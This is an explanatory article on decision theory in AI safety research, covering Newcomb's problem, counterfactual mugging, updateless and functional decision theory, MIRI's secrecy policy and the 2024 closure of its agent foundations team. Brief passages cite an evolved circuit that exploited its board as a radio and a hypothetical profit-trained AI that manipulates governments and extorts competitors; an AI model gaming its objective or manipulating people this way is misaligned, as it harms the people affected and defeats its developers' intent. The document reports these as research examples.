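# The decline of decision theory research in AI safety after 2019

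## Decision theory in AI safety up to 2019

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long worked on it, mostly to study human choices. From about 2009, a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, took it up to work out how an ideal artificial agent should choose, especially when other agents can read its source code, run copies of it or predict what it will do. The work belonged to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Within MIRI, it was part of "agent foundations", the institute's mathematical research on idealised agents. The work shrank after 2019, and people who know it well disagree about why.

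Their disagreement depends partly on what four decision theories achieved and where progress on them stalled. Under all four, an agent maximises expected utility: for each option, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use for each outcome.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

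Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The agent supposes it has learned of its own act and revises its beliefs as it would after learning any other fact. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of outcomes on options as "causal rather than merely evidential". To apply CDT, an agent models the world as a graph of causes and effects, sets its own act directly, recomputes the act's effects, and leaves everything else unchanged.

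*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on the technical explanation website Arbital, uses two stock sentences to illustrate the difference between EDT and CDT. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is clearly true, because Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stronger claim about what would have happened if Oswald had decided differently. EDT relies on conditionals like the first sentence, and CDT relies on conditionals like the second.

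The two theories recommend the same action in everyday choices but different actions in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million into box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

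An agent that follows EDT treats its choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. An agent that follows CDT does the sum differently. The boxes already hold whatever they hold, and nothing the agent does now lies upstream of the prediction. Let *p* be the probability that box B is full. Because the choice cannot change *p*, the same *p* goes into both lines:

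- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she leaves box B empty, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

With these prizes, and a predictor equally reliable about both choices, the evidential calculation favours one-boxing whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, so she doesn't need to be nearly perfect. The causal calculation favours two-boxing however accurate she is.

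EDT also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. An agent knows that smoking is correlated with a fatal cancer only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. An agent that follows CDT smokes, because refraining cannot remove the lesion. On the standard reading, EDT tells her to refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of EDT have proposed refinements that make her smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these refinements also make her two-box in Newcomb's problem.

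### Counterfactual mugging and updatelessness

Nesov (2009) described a harder case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an imaginary being who is perfectly honest and predicts people reliably, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega now asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You knew nothing of this before the toss, and the game will not be repeated.

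Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an expected 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent that has seen tails and updated its beliefs gives the heads branch a probability of zero. Paying would now cost it $100 and bring in nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. The CDT agent sees no desirable effect of paying. The EDT agent already knows how the coin fell, so its payment would give it no new evidence about the toss.

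Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, proposed an answer a few months later in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). It describes an AI's decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. In Dai's setup, the universe is a program, or a collection of possible programs, that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, such as in the agent and in a predictor's simulation. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how those programs would run if it returned that output on that input, and it returns the output whose results it prefers. It never rules out programs because they conflict with what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, it therefore still counts the heads branch, where Omega's prediction depends on its output, and so it pays.

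This became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. A policy is a complete rule from observations to acts, such as "pay if asked". *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by a LessWrong contributor writing as AlephNeil, summarizes UDT as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility, calculated with the agent's initial probabilities. The agent still responds to what it sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but it does not re-rank the policies after an observation.

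*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a MIRI technical report (Soares and Fallenstein 2014; shorter version accepted at AGI-2015), gives an argument for selecting policies. An agent that does so can always select a policy that mimics ordinary updating, but the reverse is not true. Judged in advance, the policy-selecting agent therefore cannot do worse, and it does better in cases like counterfactual mugging.

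The example puts in doubt whether the advance judgement is right for an agent that has already lost the toss, and Nesov ended his post by asking readers that question without answering it. One commenter countered with "No-mega", who pays $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only while *q* is below about a third. Defenders replied that the puzzle stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair reply about the puzzle, but the exchange shows how much an updateless agent's behaviour depends on its starting probabilities, since it ranks its policies by them whatever evidence it sees later.

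### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had been developing a related idea called timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized it as choosing as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. In 2017, he and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, presented a more developed version, functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses as if setting the output of the decision procedure it shares with its copies and predictors.

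They compare the three theories in three lines. *V* is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value, and "do" marks a change made by hand, after which only its downstream consequences are recomputed.

- EDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | act = *a*)
- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(act = *a*))
- FDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(output of my decision function = *a*))

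Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators that give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. They hold that the predictor has worked through the agent's own decision function, so when the agent imagines that function returning "one box", she has to imagine the prediction changing too. This gives her the same expected payoffs as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. She also smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and does not vary with its output. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among whole policies, as in UDT, a close relative of functional decision theory.

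Many academic philosophers were not persuaded. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz considers the variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Taking both boxes is then guaranteed to bring $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz does not deny that one-boxers tend to find the million and two-boxers tend not to, but on the traditional view this shows only that the set-up rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people will do, however they reason, and that anybody can get the money by predictably taking one box.

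Schwarz takes the agent's situation as given and asks which act is best in it, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which kind of agent does best across the whole range of situations, taking into account how often it ends up in each. Both sides accept the arithmetic, so more calculation will not settle their disagreement.

### Logical counterfactuals

FDT and UDT need an account of logical counterfactuals, which CDT does not. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has. An agent with a fixed program and a fixed input has exactly one possible output. If the program returns "one box", then "the program returns 'two boxes'" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337, yet the agent has to ask what would follow if it were true. Nobody has produced a definition of logical counterfactuals that the field accepts, and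 each of the obvious candidates fails for a different reason.

If an agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will not take an act, ordinary conditional probability doesn't define the probability of an outcome given that act. Calculating it would require dividing by the probability of the act, which is zero.

The graph method works better if the agent is given a graph in which one node stands for the output of its decision function, with arrows running to everything that depends on that output. The agent can then apply the same "do" operation as in CDT, which is how the third formula above works. Constructing the graph is the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm when the opponent's code is in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. They also ask about programs that only resemble the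 agent's, or that rely on a rough guess about the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares could offer no general procedure for drawing the arrows and called this "perhaps the largest open problem" in their theory.

A third method uses proofs instead of the diagram. The agent searches for mathematical proofs of statements like "if my program outputs this, the result is that", and acts on the best result it can prove. In logic, however, a false premise implies anything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can make the method fail in a simple problem. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

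If there were a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the ten and a conditional with a false premise counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five. Further thought does not help, because taking the five makes the sentence true.

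Yudkowsky and Soares considered the difficulty of defining counterfactuals about logical impossibilities "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were true or false, although one of the two is a contradiction, so some reasoning of this kind is evidently possible. A few years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had written that it was not clear whether questions about such counterfactuals were even meaningful. Arbital argues that philosophers had often treated causal counterfactuals as self-evident too, and that FDT is no less formal than CDT by that standard. This is a reasonable defence of FDT as philosophy, but it is less useful to a programmer who wants to build an FDT agent.

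### Why MIRI thought it mattered for AI

MIRI never proposed to run these algorithms. Soares and Fallenstein argued that tests alone cannot give high confidence in a system that may become more capable than its makers and will meet situations they never imagined. In one case they cited, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They thought that trusting a decision procedure outside its test conditions requires understanding why it should choose well, which first requires being able to state what choosing well is. They also considered the objection that a clever system would repair its own decision theory. An agent that starts out with CDT would rewrite itself, but only to do well against predictions made after the rewrite. Anyone who had copied its original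 source code earlier could still exploit it. In their example, a blackmailer with such a copy threatens damage of $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The agent declines to protect itself even when it has the chance, because it regards the blackmailer's copy as causally separate from itself. By this argument, greater intelligence would not necessarily correct an early mistake about decision theory.

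### The state of the work in 2018

By 2018, only a few people were writing publicly about decision theory for MIRI. MIRI's review of that year lists fourteen write-ups on the subject. The named authors are Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work; Abram Demski; Alex Appel, a contractor and summer intern; and Alex Mennen, another summer intern. Two research associates, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, contributed to related topics.

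Garrabrant picked out *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* as the largest public result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Earlier work had let programs read each other's code before playing, and the new version subtracted a penalty from a program's payoff for doing so. Other write-ups covered learning the right counterfactuals and the conditions under which CDT and EDT must agree.

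He had predicted the year before that decision theory would make progress of 3 ("modest"), and at the end of the year he gave it a 2 ("weak-to-modest"). In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI likewise described its recent public examples of agent foundations work as relatively small. These grades cover only published work. More of the year's research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and MIRI warned readers not to take the list as a measure of its overall progress, so the 2 is weak evidence about how the field was doing. It does show that the public output was already thin before 2019.

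More people worked on decision theory outside MIRI than within it, but they were less closely connected. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) pointed readers to two posts on EDT and CDT by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. At Oxford, Armstrong had worked out in *Anthropic Decision Theory* how agents should act when they do not know which of several copies or awakenings they are. He claimed only that following his theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal one. Amateurs and critics continued to come from LessWrong. Academic philosophers such as Schwarz had a long-running debate over Newcomb's problem that was independent of MIRI and mostly not about machines.

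### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

The forum posts listed here appeared on LessWrong, whose pages for Nesov's and Dai's original posts supply most of the dates.

- 15 November 2018: Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* appears in a full-text version.
- 22 November 2018: MIRI announces, in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), that it will keep new results private by default.
- February 2019: *Embedded Agency* appears as a paper.
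- 16 March 2019: forum post *Comparison of decision theories*.
- 5 January 2020: forum post *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*.
- 21 November 2020: forum post *UDT might not pay a Counterfactual Mugger*.
- December 2020: MIRI publishes a strategy update.
- 31 August 2021: forum post *Finite Factored Sets: Applications*.
- 15 May 2023: forum post *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*.
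- 5 November 2023: forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*.
- March 2024: discussion of *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*, the first of ten planned posts.
- Mid-2024: MIRI closes its agent foundations team.
- 21 August 2025: forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*.
- 15 March 2026: a comment in a forum discussion of the independence axiom links to Dai's proposal of 2009.

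## MIRI's account: private research, then too little time

MIRI's leaders explain the decline mainly by a lack of time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Malo Bourgon, who was MIRI's chief operating officer and became its chief executive in 2023, argued that AI systems more capable than people would probably arrive before agent foundations research could produce anything useful to the people building those systems. They came to this view over about seven years. In the first half of that period, they were most disappointed by a separate, largely private research programme, and Soares still counted decision theory among MIRI's successes.

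### A second research programme

Decision theory was central to MIRI's work at the end of 2017. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) told donors that its recent research had focused on open problems in decision theory and on related questions about agents that are part of their environment. Garrabrant divided the agent foundations work into four problems: how such an agent should decide, how it should model a world that contains it, how to keep it from creating parts with goals of their own, and how to delegate safely to another agent.

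In the same post, MIRI announced that it would explore new directions alongside this work. It hoped to hire about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers who would help run experiments. It warned that most of the experiments would not work.

MIRI already believed that it was working against a deadline. It wanted the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, to be a limited system whose developers understood what each part was doing. It did not think developers could produce such a system by repairing a finished one. It expected that most approaches to AGI would leave developers with years of extra work to align the system, or make it pursue the aims they intended. MIRI therefore thought somebody had to steer developers towards a better approach early on, and it hoped to help by finding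 gaps in existing theories of reasoning and decision-making. Under this plan, even a correct theory would be of little use if it arrived after the leading developers had settled on an approach.

### Deconfusion

In November 2018, MIRI explained the new work in a long post under Soares's name, written with several colleagues. Its central idea was "deconfusion", by which Soares meant making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. By twenty, he could think clearly about such questions because he had learned concepts that mathematicians worked out after 1700. He thought everyone was still confused in this way about "optimization" and about aiming a powerful AI at a chosen task.

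This was why MIRI valued decision theories that it never meant to implement. Soares's list of MIRI's past successes at deconfusion included timeless decision theory, its successors UDT and FDT, and logical induction, the work behind MIRI's 2016 algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He granted that machine-learning researchers used neither FDT nor logical induction, and said that the theories were not supposed to have practical relevance for them. He was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, which it could not have done a few years earlier.

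The drawback of this standard is that outsiders cannot easily check whether researchers have become less confused. Soares conceded that the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He also expected the work to be serial, because some confusions could not be cleared up until others had been. If he was right, a larger staff could speed it up only to a limited extent.

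### The new directions

Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had each contributed ideas to the new directions. The most ambitious aim was to replace the foundations of modern machine learning. Developers train most current systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are very hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent and easy to align from the start, though it did not expect the method to match machine learning's speed or efficiency. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, and to use software to study deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way. Its staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

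Progress on agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI was drawn to the new research partly because it believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Soares reported that nobody in the group expected the new research to die soon.

Soares presented the new research as running in parallel with MIRI's work on embedded agency, which included the decision theory problems and remained "a major focus". He described the two programmes as different approaches to the same kind of confusion, and told readers that if logical inductors and FDT didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. While working on the new research, he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem from the agent foundations agenda. Tiling is the preservation of an agent's chosen properties when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

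### Why MIRI kept its results private

The same post introduced a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so publishing a discovery of that kind would be safe. Probability theory was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can sort photographs of cats, though it cannot sort them by itself. Soares could not tell in advance which example MIRI's insights would resemble, and concluded that MIRI should be ready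 to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

He acknowledged that this danger was smaller if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already very close to producing AGI. New theory would then have little time to influence how developers made their systems more capable. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

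Soares also favored privacy because, he wrote, he and his colleagues had flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that no ideas would leave. Privacy also saved them the effort of explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders who, he thought, gained little from them. He compared MIRI's notes to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed their content into a few equations.

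Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback from outside scientists, give less help to others working on the same problems, and have less to show donors. Keeping secrets would also take work and strain relationships. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected to feel the full effect of most of the other drawbacks. Even so, Soares predicted that the policy would significantly speed up research on balance.

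### The dispute over secrecy

Demski, who worked under the policy until 2024, had the opposite impression, that secrecy slows research down significantly because secret work lacks the feedback that public work receives (Demski 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still thought that some work should be secret, chiefly research that could produce dangerous capabilities. Years of highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out.

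He also doubted that private results would have had much effect. People at MIRI always had the idea that if the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear to him what. Soares had given a partial answer in 2018, when he wrote that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI and that later staff would be better placed to decide what to release and to whom. This kept MIRI's options open but gave researchers no specific goal.

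Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, described an earlier and stricter form of secrecy. Her post *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) connected it with a growing expectation that AI would arrive soon. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI.) At a conference in early 2017, she heard talk of a "short timelines bug", and a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away. MIRI's leaders were among those whose estimates shortened. Many of her colleagues were then working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, since a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects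 in touch. People also discouraged her from publishing a post on when AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion would bring it closer.

The rule against asking is hard to reconcile with the benefits Soares described. He wanted staff to share ideas freely with each other and to consider the dangers only before sharing ideas outside MIRI. Under the rule Taylor remembers, colleagues could not easily learn from each other. She left before the November 2018 post, so MIRI may have relaxed the rule by then. Her account is also one person's recollection, written four years later about a period she found very distressing.

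Soares relied on reports from researchers who had worked in closed rooms, and Demski on his own years under the policy. Neither compared how much research got done with and without secrecy, so the evidence on both sides is impressionistic. Decision theory probably had more to lose from secrecy than the engineering work did, because an engineer working in private can still learn something from whether a program runs. Counterfactual mugging and UDT both began as posts on a public forum, where readers could test an idea within days.

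### What MIRI said had failed in 2020

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on the new directions but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

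Slow progress was part of the reason. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", set by the arrival of AGI, and that if work was going slowly enough, it was better to give up and try something else. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI was scaling back the new directions and looking for "new angles of attack". Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory behind the project.

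His verdict applied to the private search for an alternative to gradient descent, not to decision theory, which was part of the programmes MIRI had been running alongside it. Bourgon reported on those programmes separately and more warmly. He named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting public work. Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. Demski chose four of his own pieces, including a revised argument that a CDT agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He called this argument "a large-ish decision theory result".

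The 2020 post therefore did not announce that MIRI had given up on decision theory, but it is not good evidence that decision theory was thriving either. Bourgon cautioned that the public write-ups were unrepresentative, and most of the research in the parallel programmes was private too.

MIRI had expected privacy to speed up its new research directions, so their slow progress fits Demski's complaint about secrecy. Soares did not name secrecy as a cause, but one of the three possibilities he gave, "implementation failures on our part", could include it. After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen, and said that their next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular among other safety researchers.

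### The pessimism of 2021 and 2022

Over the next two years, MIRI looked for a better plan but did not find one. According to Bourgon's later summary for MIRI, the organization supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. The team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Soares and Yudkowsky spent much of their time writing up their views and debating them with other researchers. In late 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. The best he could suggest was to prepare for some unexpected development that would prove part of his thinking wrong.

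In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critic summarised the post as making three claims. The first was that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work. The second was that people should nevertheless try to maximise the log odds of survival, and the third was that they should do this by thinking of themselves as "dying with dignity". The critic was willing to assume the first two but found the attitude demotivating, and doubted that it would help people to improve the odds.

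The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. Someone who measures progress this way has a reason to keep working even when success is very unlikely. So Yudkowsky's pessimism alone did not justify closing a research team. MIRI's leaders also had to believe they could improve the odds more by doing something else, and in 2023 they decided they could.

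### Policy before research

Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first, and research came third.

He gave two reasons for the new order. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in late 2022 and early 2023, were better than some of its staff had expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. The second was that the public and policymakers had responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of three leading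 AI companies signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

The announcement gave no sign that the agent foundations team would close. Bourgon promised to keep investing in technical alignment research, although he doubted that it would succeed unless policy gave it more time. In April, Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications staff, wrote that MIRI was "continuing to support various technical research programs". MIRI was also setting up a research team to work on the technical side of regulation, which it hoped would have five to eight members by the end of the year.

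Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. She wanted more experimental work and more research to support safety standards, including theoretical frameworks drawing on MIRI's experience with agent foundations.

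MIRI's argument that too little time remained also depended on how quickly it thought the research could move. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, with most estimates under ten years and one at 52. By Bourgon's account, MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so the median estimate left about as much time as the programme had already had. Someone who thought the first ten years had gone well could have accepted the same estimate and continued the research. Soares and Yudkowsky may have expected AGI sooner than their colleagues did, but their conclusion also depended on expecting little from another decade of this work.

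### The closure of the team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic about the team producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities.

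MIRI had considered giving the team a different research focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under sponsorship, MIRI would have received donations on the group's behalf and reserved them for its use, as it did for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. MIRI's leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but did not explain what was wrong with the other options. They praised the team for some "stellar work" and for a real attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

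The announcement did not mention decision theory. The stated reason applied to all of the team's work, so we can infer that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected decision theory to produce useful results in time, but not whether they thought it more or less promising than the team's other work. MIRI's priorities had changed considerably. According to the same newsletter, MIRI was exploring a new website, a book and an online reference for its communications work, to persuade policymakers and the public that they urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development.

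Demski described the same event more bluntly, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He also reported that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same research.

Some outsiders who valued the research came to support the separation. One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure because he thought this kind of theory might become critical if AI systems could soon help with research. After talking to the team, he concluded that they would be better off in a separate organisation, where they could set their own agenda and would not depend on leaders who had little hope for their work. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI could now take more controversial political positions without associating the researchers with them.

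### Why drop the research while seeking a pause?

MIRI's policy goal of pausing AI development seemed to weaken any objection that time was short. One reader of the newsletter argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on problems that it believed people had to solve. Another reader similarly described the benefit of a pause as its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers make progress on alignment, so a long pause achieves little if that rate is close to zero.

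A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects whether or not their value depended on a pause. But MIRI's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member personally thought it was better for the research to exist than not.

This reply goes further than the newsletter, where Soares and Yudkowsky's stated reason was about timeframes, a problem that a long enough pause would remove. A lack of hope in agent foundations "in particular" suggests that the leaders would prefer other alignment research even if they had the time. They may also have thought a pause too unlikely to plan around, which would fit Bourgon's low estimate of policy work's chances. The staff member did not say how much either view contributed to the judgement.

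According to a footnote in the January 2024 strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. It should first enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, a pause would mainly give time for the enhancement, and present-day work on decision theory plays only a small part.

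The reader who asked about the pause had anticipated this. He wrote that even if the plan was to raise a generation of genetically enhanced children, MIRI would presumably want to give them "as much relevant prior work as possible". His argument is strongest if researchers have already found the right questions for the children to start from, because the children would lose little by setting aside work on the wrong ones.

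## The view that deep learning made the work unnecessary

Many safety researchers outside MIRI shared its worry about time but drew a different conclusion. They expected the first powerful AI systems to be neural networks, trained in much the same way as existing ones, and thought that anyone who wanted those systems to be safe should study neural networks. On this view, decision theory lost researchers to a more useful subject. The argument has four steps:

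1. Developers do not write a decision rule into a trained network, so a theorist has no rule to specify.
2. Researchers can test a network's behaviour and correct it with further training.
3. The open problems of decision theory are hard, and powerful AI may arrive before anyone solves them.
4. An hour of research is therefore worth more if a researcher spends it on existing systems.

### Prosaic alignment

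Paul Christiano made the best-known early version of this case. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He had also thought a good deal about decision theory. In the interview excerpted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he discussed how updateless theories bear on people's lives, and he thought much of the dispute about them was over words.

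In November 2016, Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour but is built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put its probability above 10%. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that depended on understanding how to think. He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

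One attraction was that researchers could start at once, since they already had simple versions of the systems in question. They did not know the details of the eventual design, but Christiano argued that there was a limit to how much this could reduce their productivity. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, knowing the right design in advance would make a researcher's work at most four times as productive as preparing for the most likely one now.

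He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. With that weighting, a 10% chance of early arrival matters slightly more than a 90% chance of late arrival (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). If AI did arrive early, developers would be more likely to have built it with existing methods.

Christiano thought prosaic AGI would need this work to be safe. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, in which they score what a system does and adjust it to score higher. That works for goals that are easy to measure. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money from its competitors. Nobody knew how to score it on what its shareholders really wanted.

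Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that being confident a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and that no argument he had seen came close. If the problem was infeasible, he wanted strong evidence, because developers would probably need it before they changed course. So he expected the research to be useful whether it succeeded or failed. This is a good answer to someone who is certain of failure, but it overlooks the possibility that the research makes enough progress to keep people hopeful but never settles whether the problem can be solved.

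Paul Christiano and MIRI had different standards of success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described MIRI as wanting a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. His standard makes it much easier to do without a complete theory of good decision-making.

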